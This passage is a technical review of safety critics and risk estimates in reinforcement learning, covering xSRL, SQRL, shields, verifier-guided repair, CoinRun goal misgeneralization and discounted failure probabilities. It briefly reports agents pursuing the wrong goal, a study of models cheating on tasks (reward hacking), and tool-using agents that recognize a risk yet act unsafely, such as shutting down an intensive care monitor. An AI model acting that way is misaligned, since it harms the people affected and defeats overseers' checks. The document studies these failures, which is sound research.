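The paper's introduction reports a risk estimation error below 33.5%, but only AdvExRL's error is that low. The graph estimated risk less accurately than reward for every agent. Shefin and colleagues suggest that SQRL's risk is hard to isolate because its training mixes task and safety. That is plausible, but SQRL is the only agent of its kind in the comparison.

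A low error here wouldn't mean the critic is calibrated. As the paper describes it, the measure compares the graph's values with the values for the agent's policy, not with how often the agent crashed. If the critic rates a fatal route at 0.1, a faithful graph will also show 0.1.

*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) checks a warning signal against consequences. It takes a quick-to-compute indicator of how critical a moment is and relates it statistically to the harm that wrong actions would do. From this it estimates how many wrong actions the agent can take without unacceptable harm. For one agent playing the Atari game Beamrider, 47% of losses fell in the 5% of cases with the smallest margins, compared with the roughly 5% expected from a useless indicator. A reviewer with little time should start with those moments, but reviewing only those would miss more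 than half of the losses.

### What the risk values added for people

Shefin and colleagues also tested their explanations on 270 people. Some saw only the two critics' values at high-risk moments, some only the CAPS graph, and some the combined xSRL graph. They then said what the agent would probably do in a high-risk state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. Thirty people saw each combination of explanation and protected agent, and everyone also answered questions about an unprotected agent under attack.

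| Explanation | Correct, unprotected agents | Correct, protected agents |
|---|---|---|
| Values only | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph only | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Graph with values | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Adding the risk and task values to the graph made no difference for the unprotected agents, where an explanation of danger ought to matter most, and raised the score by 3.7 percentage points for the protected agents. Each score is a percentage of 270 answers, so the gain is ten answers, or roughly one standard error, and could easily be chance. Shefin and colleagues conclude that combining the graph with the values works best, but their results better support the narrower conclusion that people understand an agent better from a graph of its behavior than from isolated values.

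Participants also had to pick the safer of two agents, one protected and one not. Of the 90 people in each group, 76 chose correctly with the plain graph, 73 with xSRL and 63 with the values alone. For AdvExRL, 12 of the 30 people who saw values alone chose correctly, fewer than the 15 expected from guessing. All the participants had watched videos of agents succeeding and failing, so some correct answers may have come mostly from the videos rather than the explanations.

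### From a weak spot to a shield

For debugging, xSRL compares two graphs of the same agent. The first summarizes 500 normal episodes, and developers use its risk values to find the safety-critical states. They then draw the second graph from another 500 episodes, in which an adversary overrides some of the agent's actions in those states. If a node's risk rises, or more runs from it end in a collision, the policy recovers badly from mistakes there.

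At a 50% attack rate, the overrides reduced the original agent's safety by about 72%. This shows the agent was fragile, but it's weaker evidence that the critic found the right states, because almost any agent becomes less safe when something else controls its actions. The same number of overrides in randomly chosen states would be a useful comparison.

The repair was a safety filter, which Shefin and colleagues call a shield. It uses Q_risk as its danger score and takes backup actions from a separate safety policy. The shielded agent that used AdvExRL's safety policy withstood attacks better than the other shielded agents.

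Once the shield is added, Q_risk, which previously had no effect on the agent, helps determine which action it takes. xSRL can then label each arrow in the graph a "safety decision" or a "task decision", depending on which policy chose most of the actions. These labels record which component was in control, so they are more reliable than a guess about the agent's motives. However, they don't explain the task policy's own choices. If the task policy steers around an obstacle without help, xSRL labels that a task decision.

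The shield also makes the critic's forecasts out of date. Q_risk predicts the risk if the task policy chooses every later action, but the safety policy may now intervene. Unless the developers retrain the critic, its risk estimates for the protected agent will tend to be too high. *Bresa* (2025) describes a robot-control method in which a risk critic switches between a task policy and a recovery policy from the start and keeps learning while the robot explores.

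### Repairing the policy with counterexamples

*Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) proposes changing the faulty policy itself, which a shield leaves unchanged. In this paper, a counterexample is a starting state from which the policy fails. The paper's safety critic predicts a different quantity from Q_risk.

Suppose m(s) measures how far state s is from being unsafe, with negative values for unsafe states. For a robot, m could be its distance from the nearest obstacle, less the clearance it needs. The safety value of a starting state is the smallest margin along the run that follows:

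S(s₀) = min_t m(s_t).

If the margins during a run are 2.0, 0.8, −0.1 and 1.5 meters, the safety value is −0.1. Unlike a discounted sum of costs, this value depends only on the worst moment of the run.

The repair is a loop:

1. A verifier searches for a starting state from which the current policy fails. If it proves that there is none, the repair is finished.
2. The algorithm adds the new counterexample to a list.
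3. It adjusts the policy so that the predicted safety value of every start on the list is at least zero, while preserving performance as far as possible. It adjusts the critic at the same time.
4. The verifier checks the new policy.

The critic is included for step 3. Running the policy in its environment gives the true safety value, but it usually gives the optimizer no gradient, meaning no indication of how a small change to the policy would alter the result. The critic provides a gradient because it is a neural network.

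An inaccurate critic can also mislead the optimizer. If it predicts +0.2 for a start from which the robot still hits a wall, the requirement appears to be met, so the optimizer doesn't correct the policy and the verifier finds the same failure again. This loop could continue forever if the critic never changed, so it makes sense to repair the critic and the policy together. Even with a better critic, the repair may never finish. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) proves that this kind of repair always finishes for some restricted models but can fail to finish in a more general setting.

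The critic's errors can waste time, but they can't make the verifier approve an unsafe policy, because the verifier checks the policy and not the critic. That protection disappears if developers instead use a falsifier, a program that looks for failures but can't prove there are none. The critic influences the policy's weights during repair, but the finished policy can run without it.

The 2024 proposal includes no experiment, so it gives no evidence of how well the critic works in this role. Two later methods have results for repair guided by a verifier, but neither uses a safety critic.

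### Measured repairs without a critic

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) repairs decision-tree policies. Its verifier calculates every state the policy could reach. If any are unsafe, the method traces them back to earlier states, where the policy still has time to avoid the failure, and starts half of the new training episodes there. It also replaces the value critic with a newly trained one, because the training data have changed.

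In a task where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, the repaired policy provably reached the goal from every allowed start in 53 of 60 runs. The same loop without counterexamples succeeded in 46, so most of the benefit came from further training and repeated checking. In CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with at least 85.2 without counterexamples. The verifier did not prove any CartPole policy safe for all 200 steps, mostly because it ran out of memory.

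*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) comes closer to showing what a good safety critic could contribute. Its method changes a controller's actions only in selected regions of the state space. Choosing those regions is easier with knowledge of the losing set, the states from which failure is unavoidable, such as those in which a car is already going too fast to stop. In a car-following task, verification and repair took an average of 163 seconds without this knowledge, 29 seconds when the method worked out parts of the losing set as it went, and 3 seconds when it had the exact set. A safety critic could supply similar information for systems too complex for such calculations, but only as an estimate, whereas the verifier's losing regions are proven, given a sound model of how the system moves.

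Both papers also found that ordinary testing can miss failures. One of Kresse and colleagues' controllers showed no unsafe behavior in 1,000 simulated runs but failed verification, though the verifier may have been too conservative. König and colleagues gave a clearer example, a CartPole policy that had a nearly perfect average score but failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starts. A few hundred runs of that policy would almost certainly include no failures, so a risk critic trained on them would have no direct evidence that the policy could fail.

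## Whether the policy acts on what the critic predicts

An agent like the one Byrnes proposes picks actions by comparing value estimates. In most actor-critic agents, the critic helps train the policy, which then runs without it, so the policy's actions may not match the critic's estimates of what is dangerous.

### How a critic reaches the policy

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is a common algorithm for training such agents. The agent acts for a while, and PPO then uses the critic to work out whether each action turned out better than expected. For a single step, the comparison is the bracketed error from the temporal-difference update, with reward in place of cost:

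r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Training makes the action more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative. A cost critic influences the policy the same way, through the cost advantage.

Because only training needs the critic, designers can give it information that the policy will never have. *Look Forward to Walk Backward* (2026), on legged robots, gives its critic exact values of quantities that the policy can only estimate. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) gives the critic, but not the policy, input showing which thrusters have failed. In one test, this raised the success rate from 4.8% to 66.4%, even though the policy had no memory from which to work out the fault. So if this critic's estimate dropped when a thruster failed, an auditor couldn't conclude that the policy had detected the failure.

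The critic can also be a much smaller network than the policy. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) trained language models with critics that saw evidence withheld from the policy. Cutting the critics' size by 85% and 79% lowered the models' overall accuracy by only 2.5 and 1.7 percentage points, respectively.

The policy and the critic need different information, even when they receive the same observations. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The policy needs to distinguish defective parts from good ones. If the policy never makes a mistake, the critic needs only the number of parts left, because that determines the future reward. A cost critic for this policy would output zero for good and defective parts alike.

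Garcin and colleagues also trained actors and critics as separate networks, so that the comparison above was the only link between them. When they changed what the critic's network learned to represent, the policy collected different data, but its network didn't extract a significantly larger share of the information about value in that data. If the same is true of cost critics, a cost critic could keep a policy away from hazards during training without the policy learning to recognize them.

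### The agent that ran through the wall

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent still acts competently in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

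They then checked whether the critic had learned the same wrong goal as the actor by showing it 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. So far, the actor and the critic seem to agree, since both favor the end of the level over the coin.

Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall to test whether it had learned to move right or to reach the wall. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time, whereas an agent that followed the critic's estimate would have stopped just before the wall or come back after passing through it.

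The PPO comparison shows how this can happen. Suppose the critic's estimate drops from 9 to 7 as the agent goes through the wall. With no reward and γ = 0.999, the comparison gives about −2, so further training would discourage the step. But the agent wasn't training during the test, and it had never been past the wall in training, so it had no chance to learn to stop.

The actor and critic were separate outputs on top of the same image-processing layers, so sharing most of a network doesn't guarantee that they will agree. Langosco and colleagues add that such a disagreement could cause failures even if the critic had learned the true value function.

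This critic predicted reward, and the agent had no cost signal, so the experiment shows that a gap between actor and critic is possible but doesn't measure the gap for cost. The gap also appeared only in an unusual situation. On ordinary levels, moving right is the same as reaching the wall, so an auditor who compared the actor with the critic there would have found no gap.

Later studies returned to the agent's behavior. In *CoinRun* (2023), a newly trained agent went to the end of the level and jumped up and down there forever, ignoring the coin to its left. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows how to check what a policy is pursuing without looking at its critic. It scores trained policies by a reward not used in training, such as a point when a mouse reaches the corner of a maze instead of the cheese. An auditor could do the same with costs by counting how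 often the policy runs into each of several possible hazards.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. This improved its performance, but when the methods used the agent's internal state to time these requests, the requests came only after the agent had made mistakes. This is a reason to doubt that such signals can serve as an early warning.

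### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) earlier examined what a CoinRun agent's value estimate depended on. Because the only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin, the estimate is roughly the probability of finishing the level, with later success counting for slightly less. A low estimate therefore means the agent is likely to fail, which makes this reward critic more relevant to danger than most.

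Hilton and colleagues used attribution, which divides the estimate among the features that a layer of the network has detected. Coins usually raised the estimate, while buzzsaws and enemies usually lowered it. But this division can mislead. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the long wall beside it, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The total is the same, but in the second case the wall looks like a hazard.

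To test the features, they edited the network's weights so that later layers no longer received the buzzsaw feature. In another version, they removed the feature for enemies moving left. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded which object caused each failure.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
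| No buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| No left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Each edit made the agent much worse at avoiding the intended hazard and had little effect on the others. The increase for enemies moving right probably occurred because enemies can turn around. The edited agent could still detect buzzsaws to some extent, since the original agent failed more often, on 32.2% of levels, when the buzzsaws were invisible. The network must have other ways of recognizing buzzsaws, which an auditor who monitored only this feature would miss.

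Hilton and colleagues found these features through the value function, and removing them changed what the policy did. This is good evidence that the value function and policy relied on some of the same danger signals, but not that the policy acted on the value estimate. The edits affected a layer that feeds both. The network's last layer computes the value estimate and the scores for the nine possible actions side by side, and neither is an input to the other, so overwriting the value estimate would not change the agent's actions.

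One perception error came close to testing whether the policy acts on the critic's predictions. For a single frame, the network misidentified the agent's own crouching figure as a buzzsaw, and the value estimate fell from 94% to 85%. The agent's behavior didn't change, but this is weak evidence because a single frame leaves little time for it to change.

A feature that affects an agent's behavior on familiar levels may also stop affecting it elsewhere. The coin raised this agent's value estimate, but the agent ran past the coin when it was in a new place. When Hilton and colleagues trained an agent on only 100 levels, the features behind its value estimate mostly picked out irrelevant background objects. The estimate rose smoothly as the agent moved through a level, which suggests that the network had memorized how long each level took.

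### Making the estimate part of the decision

A designer can make sure that a risk estimate affects what an agent does by putting it between the policy and its actions, as a safety filter does. *CORA* (2026), a filter for agents that operate phone apps, scores the risk of each proposed action and intervenes when the score passes a conformal threshold. On 1,075 held-out cases, it intervened about 10% of the time, and the rate of harmful actions that went ahead was 2.42%, against a target of at most 5%.

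As with xSRL's shield, the filter, not the policy, responds to the score, and the policy may keep proposing dangerous actions. The score's exact value makes no difference below the threshold.

In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) instead give the estimate to the policy as an extra input. A separate network learns to predict how many steps remain before the agent reaches an unsafe state. If a robot crashes at step 50, the training label for step 47 is 3. If it never crashes, every step gets the maximum label, which is 40 or 80 depending on the task. The network outputs a probability for each range of step counts, and the policy receives these probabilities along with its usual observations.

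The network learns from the agent's recent history, which includes runs by older versions of the policy, so its output is not quite a forecast for the current policy. Mani and colleagues want it to reflect the danger of the state itself, since driving in the wrong lane is dangerous under any policy.

The first test of the idea was in a small grid world where the agent has to cross an island without falling into the water. An ordinary agent learned to move back and forth between two or three squares near the start, which was safe but useless. An agent that also received its distance from the nearest water explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal.

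They then added the learned estimate to several existing algorithms. The table shows the results for constrained policy optimization (CPO), which already has a cost critic. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Task | Performance, CPO | With estimate | Harm in training, CPO | With estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 4,154 | 7,176 | 6,667 drops | 4,797 drops |
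| Driving in traffic | 8.8% success | 47% success | 2,715 total cost | 1,997 total cost |
| Reaching a goal among hazards | 6.25 | 11.63 | 1.61 cost per 100 steps | 1.49 |
| Pressing buttons among hazards | 0.91 | 2.21 | 1.64 cost per 100 steps | 1.53 |

Performance improved more than safety. Harm fell by more than a quarter in the first two tasks but only by about 7% in the others. With another algorithm, CRPO, success at driving rose from 22% to 53%, while the total cost fell only from 2,966 to 2,889. The results also varied a lot between runs. The 47% for driving has a spread of 34 percentage points. An agent that gets more done at about the same cost may well be using the estimate, but perhaps mainly to learn where it can safely be bolder.

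The estimate helped more when hazards were harder to detect. In the goal-reaching task, it raised the return from 6.45 to 11.63 for agents with distance sensors and from 2.54 to 8.13 for agents with color cameras. With cameras, the cost per 100 steps also fell from 2.0 to 1.7.

In one version of the experiment, Mani and colleagues gave the policy a single number, the expected likelihood of failure under the current policy, instead of the probabilities for different distances. This brought no improvement, which they attribute to CPO's cost critic already capturing the information. That can't be the whole explanation, because the cost critic is used only during training and provides no input to the policy when it chooses an action. The policy may have been able to infer the number from its observations, or it may have learned to ignore it.

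Mani and colleagues also trained the risk estimate on the button task, froze it and gave it to an agent learning the goal task. That agent learned faster than ordinary CPO. A frozen input is unlikely to help a policy that ignores it, so this is fairly strong evidence that the policy used the estimate. It doesn't show how the policy used it, and they never overwrote the estimate in a trained agent with a higher one to see whether the agent became more careful.

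A policy that relies on the estimate also inherits its mistakes. Mani and colleagues describe an agent at the start of a long one-way track that leads to an unsafe state. The agent can't avoid the unsafe state, but the estimate rates the starting state as safe because the danger is many steps away.

### Moving the hazard and changing the estimate

Suppose a robot has a cost head and slows down near boxes. To find out whether the head's estimate has anything to do with the slowing, an experimenter would have to intervene twice:

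1. Move the hazard. Run the same scene with the box in the robot's path and then against the wall, and record both the estimate and the robot's speed.
2. Change the estimate. Leave the box where it is, raise or lower the head's estimate, and see whether the robot's speed follows.

In the first step, if the estimate rises when the box is in the way but the robot drives on, the policy isn't acting on the danger that the head predicts. If the robot slows down while the estimate stays flat, the policy must be detecting the box in some other way. If the estimate rises and the robot slows down, the box could still be affecting each separately, so the second step is necessary.

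How to change the estimate depends on how the agent is built. If the estimate is an input to the policy or to a filter, the experimenter can overwrite it. If the head sits beside the policy, as the value output did in CoinRun, overwriting the estimate has no effect on the policy. The experimenter instead has to change the representation that both read so that the predicted cost rises. Any large enough disturbance might change the robot's behavior, so a random change of the same size is needed for comparison. If the robot slows down only after the targeted change, the result shows that the policy uses the information behind the estimate, rather than the estimate itself.

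Researchers have carried out parts of this test on other kinds of agents. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets in which a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. They trained simple classifiers to read from the agent's internal state where it would go and which way it would push each box. These classifiers did far better than ones that saw only the board, so they were using information in the agent rather than just solving the puzzle themselves. By altering the internal state to represent a different plan, the researchers could also steer the agent into carrying it out. The same procedure would work for danger if the experimenter looked for "a collision will happen here" instead of "a box will move here".

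*ForeSight* (2026) tried the second step on language models, with the necessary comparisons. It found a direction in the model's internal state that predicts harmful answers and shifted the state along that direction while the model was writing.

| Change to the internal state | Harmfulness score | Answers judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.426 | 79.3% |
| Toward lower risk | 0.338 | 70.0% |
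| Toward higher risk | 0.650 | 81.5% |
| Random direction | 0.401 | 74.4% |

The shift toward lower risk reduced harmful answers by 9.3 percentage points, but a random shift reduced them by 4.9, so only about half of the effect can be credited to the direction of the shift. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) steers a model away from cheating on its task and also measures whether the model still succeeds at the task, since a model that can no longer do anything will also stop cheating. *RealControlBench* (2026) treats reading safety information from an agent's internal state as a first step and manipulating that information as the next.

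In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) come closest to moving the hazard. They took 157 records of language-model agents using software tools and changed one risk factor at a time. In one example, a user asks the agent to shut down a computer at midnight. The computer is running a video editor in the original record and an intensive care monitor in the altered one. They tested 20 models on 1,249 such cases and scored separately whether the model identified the risk in its written reasoning and whether its next action was safe.

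Models that recognized the risk tended to act more safely, but some recognized it and acted unsafely anyway. When Shang and colleagues removed the chance for someone to review an action before it took effect, 52.3% of previously safe cases became unsafe. Written reasoning isn't a cost head, and it can omit things that affect the model's choice. Still, this gap between recognizing a risk and acting safely resembles the one in CoinRun, except that it concerns harm.

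None of these experiments both moves a hazard and changes a learned cost estimate in the same agent. The agents built by Mani and colleagues would be convenient for this test because the estimate is an ordinary input to their policy. An experimenter could put a trained robot in an open space, replace its estimate with one that predicts a crash within four steps, and see whether it brakes. That combination would never have occurred in training, so an erratic reaction would be hard to interpret. Making small changes to the estimate first, or swapping estimates between similar-looking scenes, would be better.

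## Critics that predict the probability of failure

An ordinary cost estimate combines how likely harm is, how bad it would be and how soon it would come. Some designers simplify this by counting only one kind of harm, such as a fall, and ending the episode when it happens. The total cost of an episode is then either 0 or 1, and its average is the chance of failure. A critic that predicted this chance would be easy to interpret. Several well-known critics are described as predicting it, but most of them output a different number.

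### An equation for the chance of failing

Let I(s) be 1 if state s is a failure and 0 otherwise. Let P(s, a) be the probability that the agent has failed or ever will, if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. If the agent has already failed, P is 1. If it hasn't, P is the average chance of failure over the states it might reach next. Both cases fit into one equation:

P(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) E[P(s′, a′)].

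The factor 1 − I(s) stops the count at the first failure. Without it, a robot lying on the floor would add 1 to the count at every step. Suppose a robot beside a staircase has a 10% chance of falling on its next step, and otherwise reaches level ground, where its chance of ever falling is 5%. Its P is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.145.

This equation is hard to use as it stands. For a robot that stands still forever in a safe state, it reduces to P = P, which is true of any number, so training could settle on a wrong value. The correct value can also be useless because it can be the same in every state. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) point out in *EigenSafe* that the probability of staying safe forever is typically zero in every state unless the system can be made safe with probability 1. For example, a robot with a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling at each step will eventually fall wherever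 it starts, so a perfect critic would output 1 everywhere.

Adding a discount factor solves both problems:

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ E[Q(s′, a′)].

For the robot that stands still, the equation is now Q = γQ, so Q must be zero. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) trained a critic with this equation, as did *Recovery RL* (2020). xSRL's Q_risk is a later critic of the same type.

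### Learning about danger before a new task

Srinivasan and colleagues call their method SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning). It has two phases because an agent can't learn what causes failure without failing, and it's better to fail where failures do little harm.

In pre-training, the agent learns an easier task in a setting that tolerates failures, such as a simulator. The policy learns with soft actor-critic while the critic learns from the policy's most recent runs. During these runs, the agent favors actions whose predicted probability of failure is just below a limit, normally 0.1, so the critic gets data about the boundary between safe and unsafe actions.

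In fine-tuning, the agent learns a harder task while the critic restricts its actions. At each step, the agent samples several actions from the policy, discards those whose estimated probability of failure is above the limit, and chooses among the rest according to the policy's probabilities. If every action is above the limit, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. Training also penalizes the policy for proposing actions with high estimates.

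The 2020 experiments were all simulated. In the first, an agent with noisy movements had to reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or taking a longer route around them. It fell into the lava about 1% of the time while learning. In the second, a four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 meters per second had to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, roughly a third as often as with soft actor-critic alone. In the third, a robot hand had to turn a cube further than before. SQRL dropped the cube least often of all the methods, but soft actor-critic did better at the task.

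The agent's route also depended on the limit. With a limit of 0.05, it walked around the lava, and with 0.2 it went straight between the pits. For the filter, raising the limit fourfold is equivalent to dividing every estimate by four, so the change in route is decent evidence that the estimate affected what the agent did. It isn't a clean test, because the limit also affects training. And neither the route nor the failure rates show whether an action rated 0.1 led to failure 10% of the time.

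### What the discount does to the number

Under the discounted equation, a certain failure k steps away has a value of γ^k. The table shows what a perfect critic would output.

| Steps until certain failure | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

With a discount of 0.95, the predicted probability of a failure that is certain to happen in ten steps is only about 0.6. Srinivasan and colleagues used 0.7 for most tasks and 0.65 for the lava task. The walking robot's episodes last up to 500 steps, but at 0.7, a fall that is certain to happen in just seven steps gets a predicted probability of 0.08, which is below the limit of 0.1 and therefore allowed.

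A small but constant risk is even easier to miss. Suppose a robot has a 4.5% chance of falling at every step. It has a 99% chance of falling within 100 steps, but a perfect critic with a discount of 0.7 would rate the risk at 0.095. SQRL comes with a proof that, given a perfect critic and some other strong assumptions, the filtered policy keeps the discounted probability of failure below the limit. Because of the discount, a limit of 0.1 doesn't mean that at most 10% of episodes end in a fall.

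A short horizon can still suit a filter, which only has to intervene while there is time to avoid the failure. The discounted number is also a probability, but of a different event. If a random draw ended the run with probability 1 − γ after every step, Q would be the probability that the agent fails before the draw ends the run. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets the discount this way in a related safety equation, and *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does so for the chance of arriving somewhere safely. The imaginary run lasts 3.3 steps on average at a discount of 0.7, 20 steps at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a random stopping rule into the agent's objective and warns against confusing such a modeled ending with a physical failure.

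An SQRL estimate of 0.1 could be a well-calibrated forecast for the next few steps, but it is misleading if read as the chance that the robot will fall at all.

### Getting the probability back

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, tried to undo the effect of the discount. Their agents must reach a goal at the lowest possible cost without entering an unsafe state, while keeping the chance of success above a chosen level. One equation they consider gives the goal a value of 1 and unsafe states a value of 0, and discounts by a factor γ at each step before the agent reaches either. Success after T steps therefore counts as γ^T instead of 1, so the estimated chance of success is too low whenever the goal is far away.

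This error is cautious for their agents because the discount understates the chance of success, but in a failure critic the same discount is dangerous because it understates the chance of failure.

The remedy is a compensation factor, the average of γ^T over successful runs only, where T is the number of steps to the goal. The discounted value equals the probability of success times this factor, so dividing by the factor recovers the probability. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and takes 50 steps whenever it succeeds, then at γ = 0.99 the discounted value is 0.9 × 0.605, or about 0.54. Dividing by 0.605 gives 0.9 again. A separate network learns the factor from successful runs, with each state T steps before the goal labeled γ^T.

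Pan and colleagues checked this in FrozenLake, a small grid world where they could compare the estimates with the true probability of reaching the goal safely. They found the corrected estimate much less conservative and better calibrated. Unlike the uncorrected value, however, it can exceed the true probability. The division is also only approximate for their main algorithm, which uses a different equation with more frequent feedback.

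The same correction would be harder to apply to a failure critic. The factor would have to come from failed runs, and a well-trained agent produces few of them. Dividing by the factor also magnifies errors. At a discount of 0.7, a failure 20 steps away has a factor of 0.0008, so an error of 0.01 in the critic's output would become an error of about 12 in a probability that should lie between 0 and 1. The obvious first step would be to train with a discount closer to 1, though Pan and colleagues note that this alone doesn't remove the problem for long tasks.

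Jang and colleagues instead define the probability of staying safe for a fixed number of steps, t, which needs no discount. The chance of surviving t + 1 steps from a state is the average chance of surviving t steps from the next state. Over long periods, this probability approaches a constant times φ(s)λ^t, where λ describes the whole policy and φ(s) describes how safe state s is compared with the others. If λ is 0.999, each additional 1,000 steps multiply the chance of survival by about 0.37. The chance of surviving a long run is twice as high from a state with twice the φ. Their method learns λ and φ, but calculating the probability also requires the constant.

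*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) likewise predicts safety over a limited number of future steps. In a test with disturbances on flat terrain, its critic warned of failures an average of 30 steps ahead, compared with 12 for SafeFall, an existing fall predictor. It also raised more false alarms, which the paper defends as the right trade-off where failures are serious.

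### Raising the estimate on purpose

Since failures are expensive, a designer may prefer a critic that overstates them. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, built one by adding a term to the training loss:

loss = α (E_data[Q] − E_policy[Q]) + ½ E[(temporal-difference error)²].

The first average is over actions in the recorded data, and the second is over actions that the current policy would choose in the same states. Training minimizes the loss, so it lowers the estimates for recorded actions and, because the second average is subtracted, raises the estimates for the policy's actions. If the policy's actions match the recorded ones, the two effects cancel out.

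If a table holds the values, the result of one update has a simple form. The new estimate is the usual training target plus α(π/β − 1), where π is the policy's probability of choosing the action and β is the action's share of the data. Here is an example with α = 0.05:

| | Share of data | Policy's probability | Usual target | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 20% | 60% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
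| Action B | 80% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.075 |

The two actions are equally dangerous, but the critic now rates A as almost three times as dangerous as B. On average over the policy's actions, the critic overstates the risk, at 0.15 instead of 0.10, but it understates the risk of B, so not every estimate it makes is "conservative". This pattern is useful in training because a policy tends to drift toward actions that it has rarely tried and whose risk the critic may underestimate.

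Discounting also counteracts the inflation. Bharadhwaj and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 in episodes of 500 steps. Without inflation, the critic would assign a value of about 0.05 to a failure that is certain to happen in 300 steps, and the extra term might not raise that to the true probability of 1.

### The bound and its size

The paper proves an upper bound on the chance that a newly updated policy fails, which holds with high probability:

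χ + ζ − Δ/(1−γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_C/(1−γ)².

Here χ is the failure rate the designer allows, and ζ is the error from estimating the old policy's failure rate from a limited number of runs. Δ is the average overestimate in the cost advantage. The last term accounts for the change from the old policy to the new one, where δ limits how much the policy may change and ε_C is the largest average cost advantage in any state. The overestimate has a minus sign, so in theory a more pessimistic critic gives a safer policy.

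The bound is far too loose to be informative at the settings used in the experiments, so the support for the method comes from its experimental results. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and the paper's worst-case value of 2 for ε_C, the last term is about 2,800, although a probability can't exceed 1. For the inflation to cancel that term, Δ would have to be about 28, but the paper caps the critic's estimates at 1. Bringing the last term under 1 would require an ε_C below about 0.0007.

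Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks. In two of them, a point-shaped agent and a car had to avoid traps in a maze. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it or without pushing it out of bounds. In the fifth, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. The method had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe-exploration methods and learned the tasks about as well or better. Constrained policy optimization and a method with an ensemble of 20 safety critics eventually got close to zero failures too, but took longer. Even with an allowed failure rate of zero, the agents failed quite often at first because the critic was still inaccurate.

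The amount of inflation seems to have mattered little, since performance was nearly the same with α at 0.05, 0.5 and 5. The way the agent picks its actions may explain this. It samples up to 100 candidates and takes the one with the lowest estimate among those that pass the threshold, or the lowest of all if none pass. Taken literally, this rule always selects the candidate with the lowest estimate. Adding 0.3 to every estimate would not change any choice, so the filter depends on the critic's ranking and hardly at all on its probabilities.

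The threshold equals (1 − γ) times the gap between the allowed failure rate and the rate in the previous round of training, so it isn't a tolerable probability either. With 3% allowed and 1% observed, it is 0.0002. If the agent failed more often than allowed, the threshold is negative, and no action can pass because a probability can't be below zero. The limit of 100 candidates exists partly for this kind of problem, since a critic whose estimates were greatly inflated would otherwise reject every action and the program would never continue.

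A deliberately inflated score can prevent accidents while overstating the risk. *SEVI* (2026), a method for training robots in the real world, takes the higher of two critics' risk predictions and chooses a cut-off for each task from 50 successful and 50 failed runs. The cut-offs are 0.44 for plucking a block, 0.61 for transporting a nut and 0.65 for inserting a USB plug, so a score of 0.5 would count as too risky in the first task and acceptable in the other two. The cut-offs work well enough that changing them and the cut-offs for uncertainty by 20% altered the success rate by less than 9%. But there is no good reason to read a score of 0.5 as an even chance of failure.

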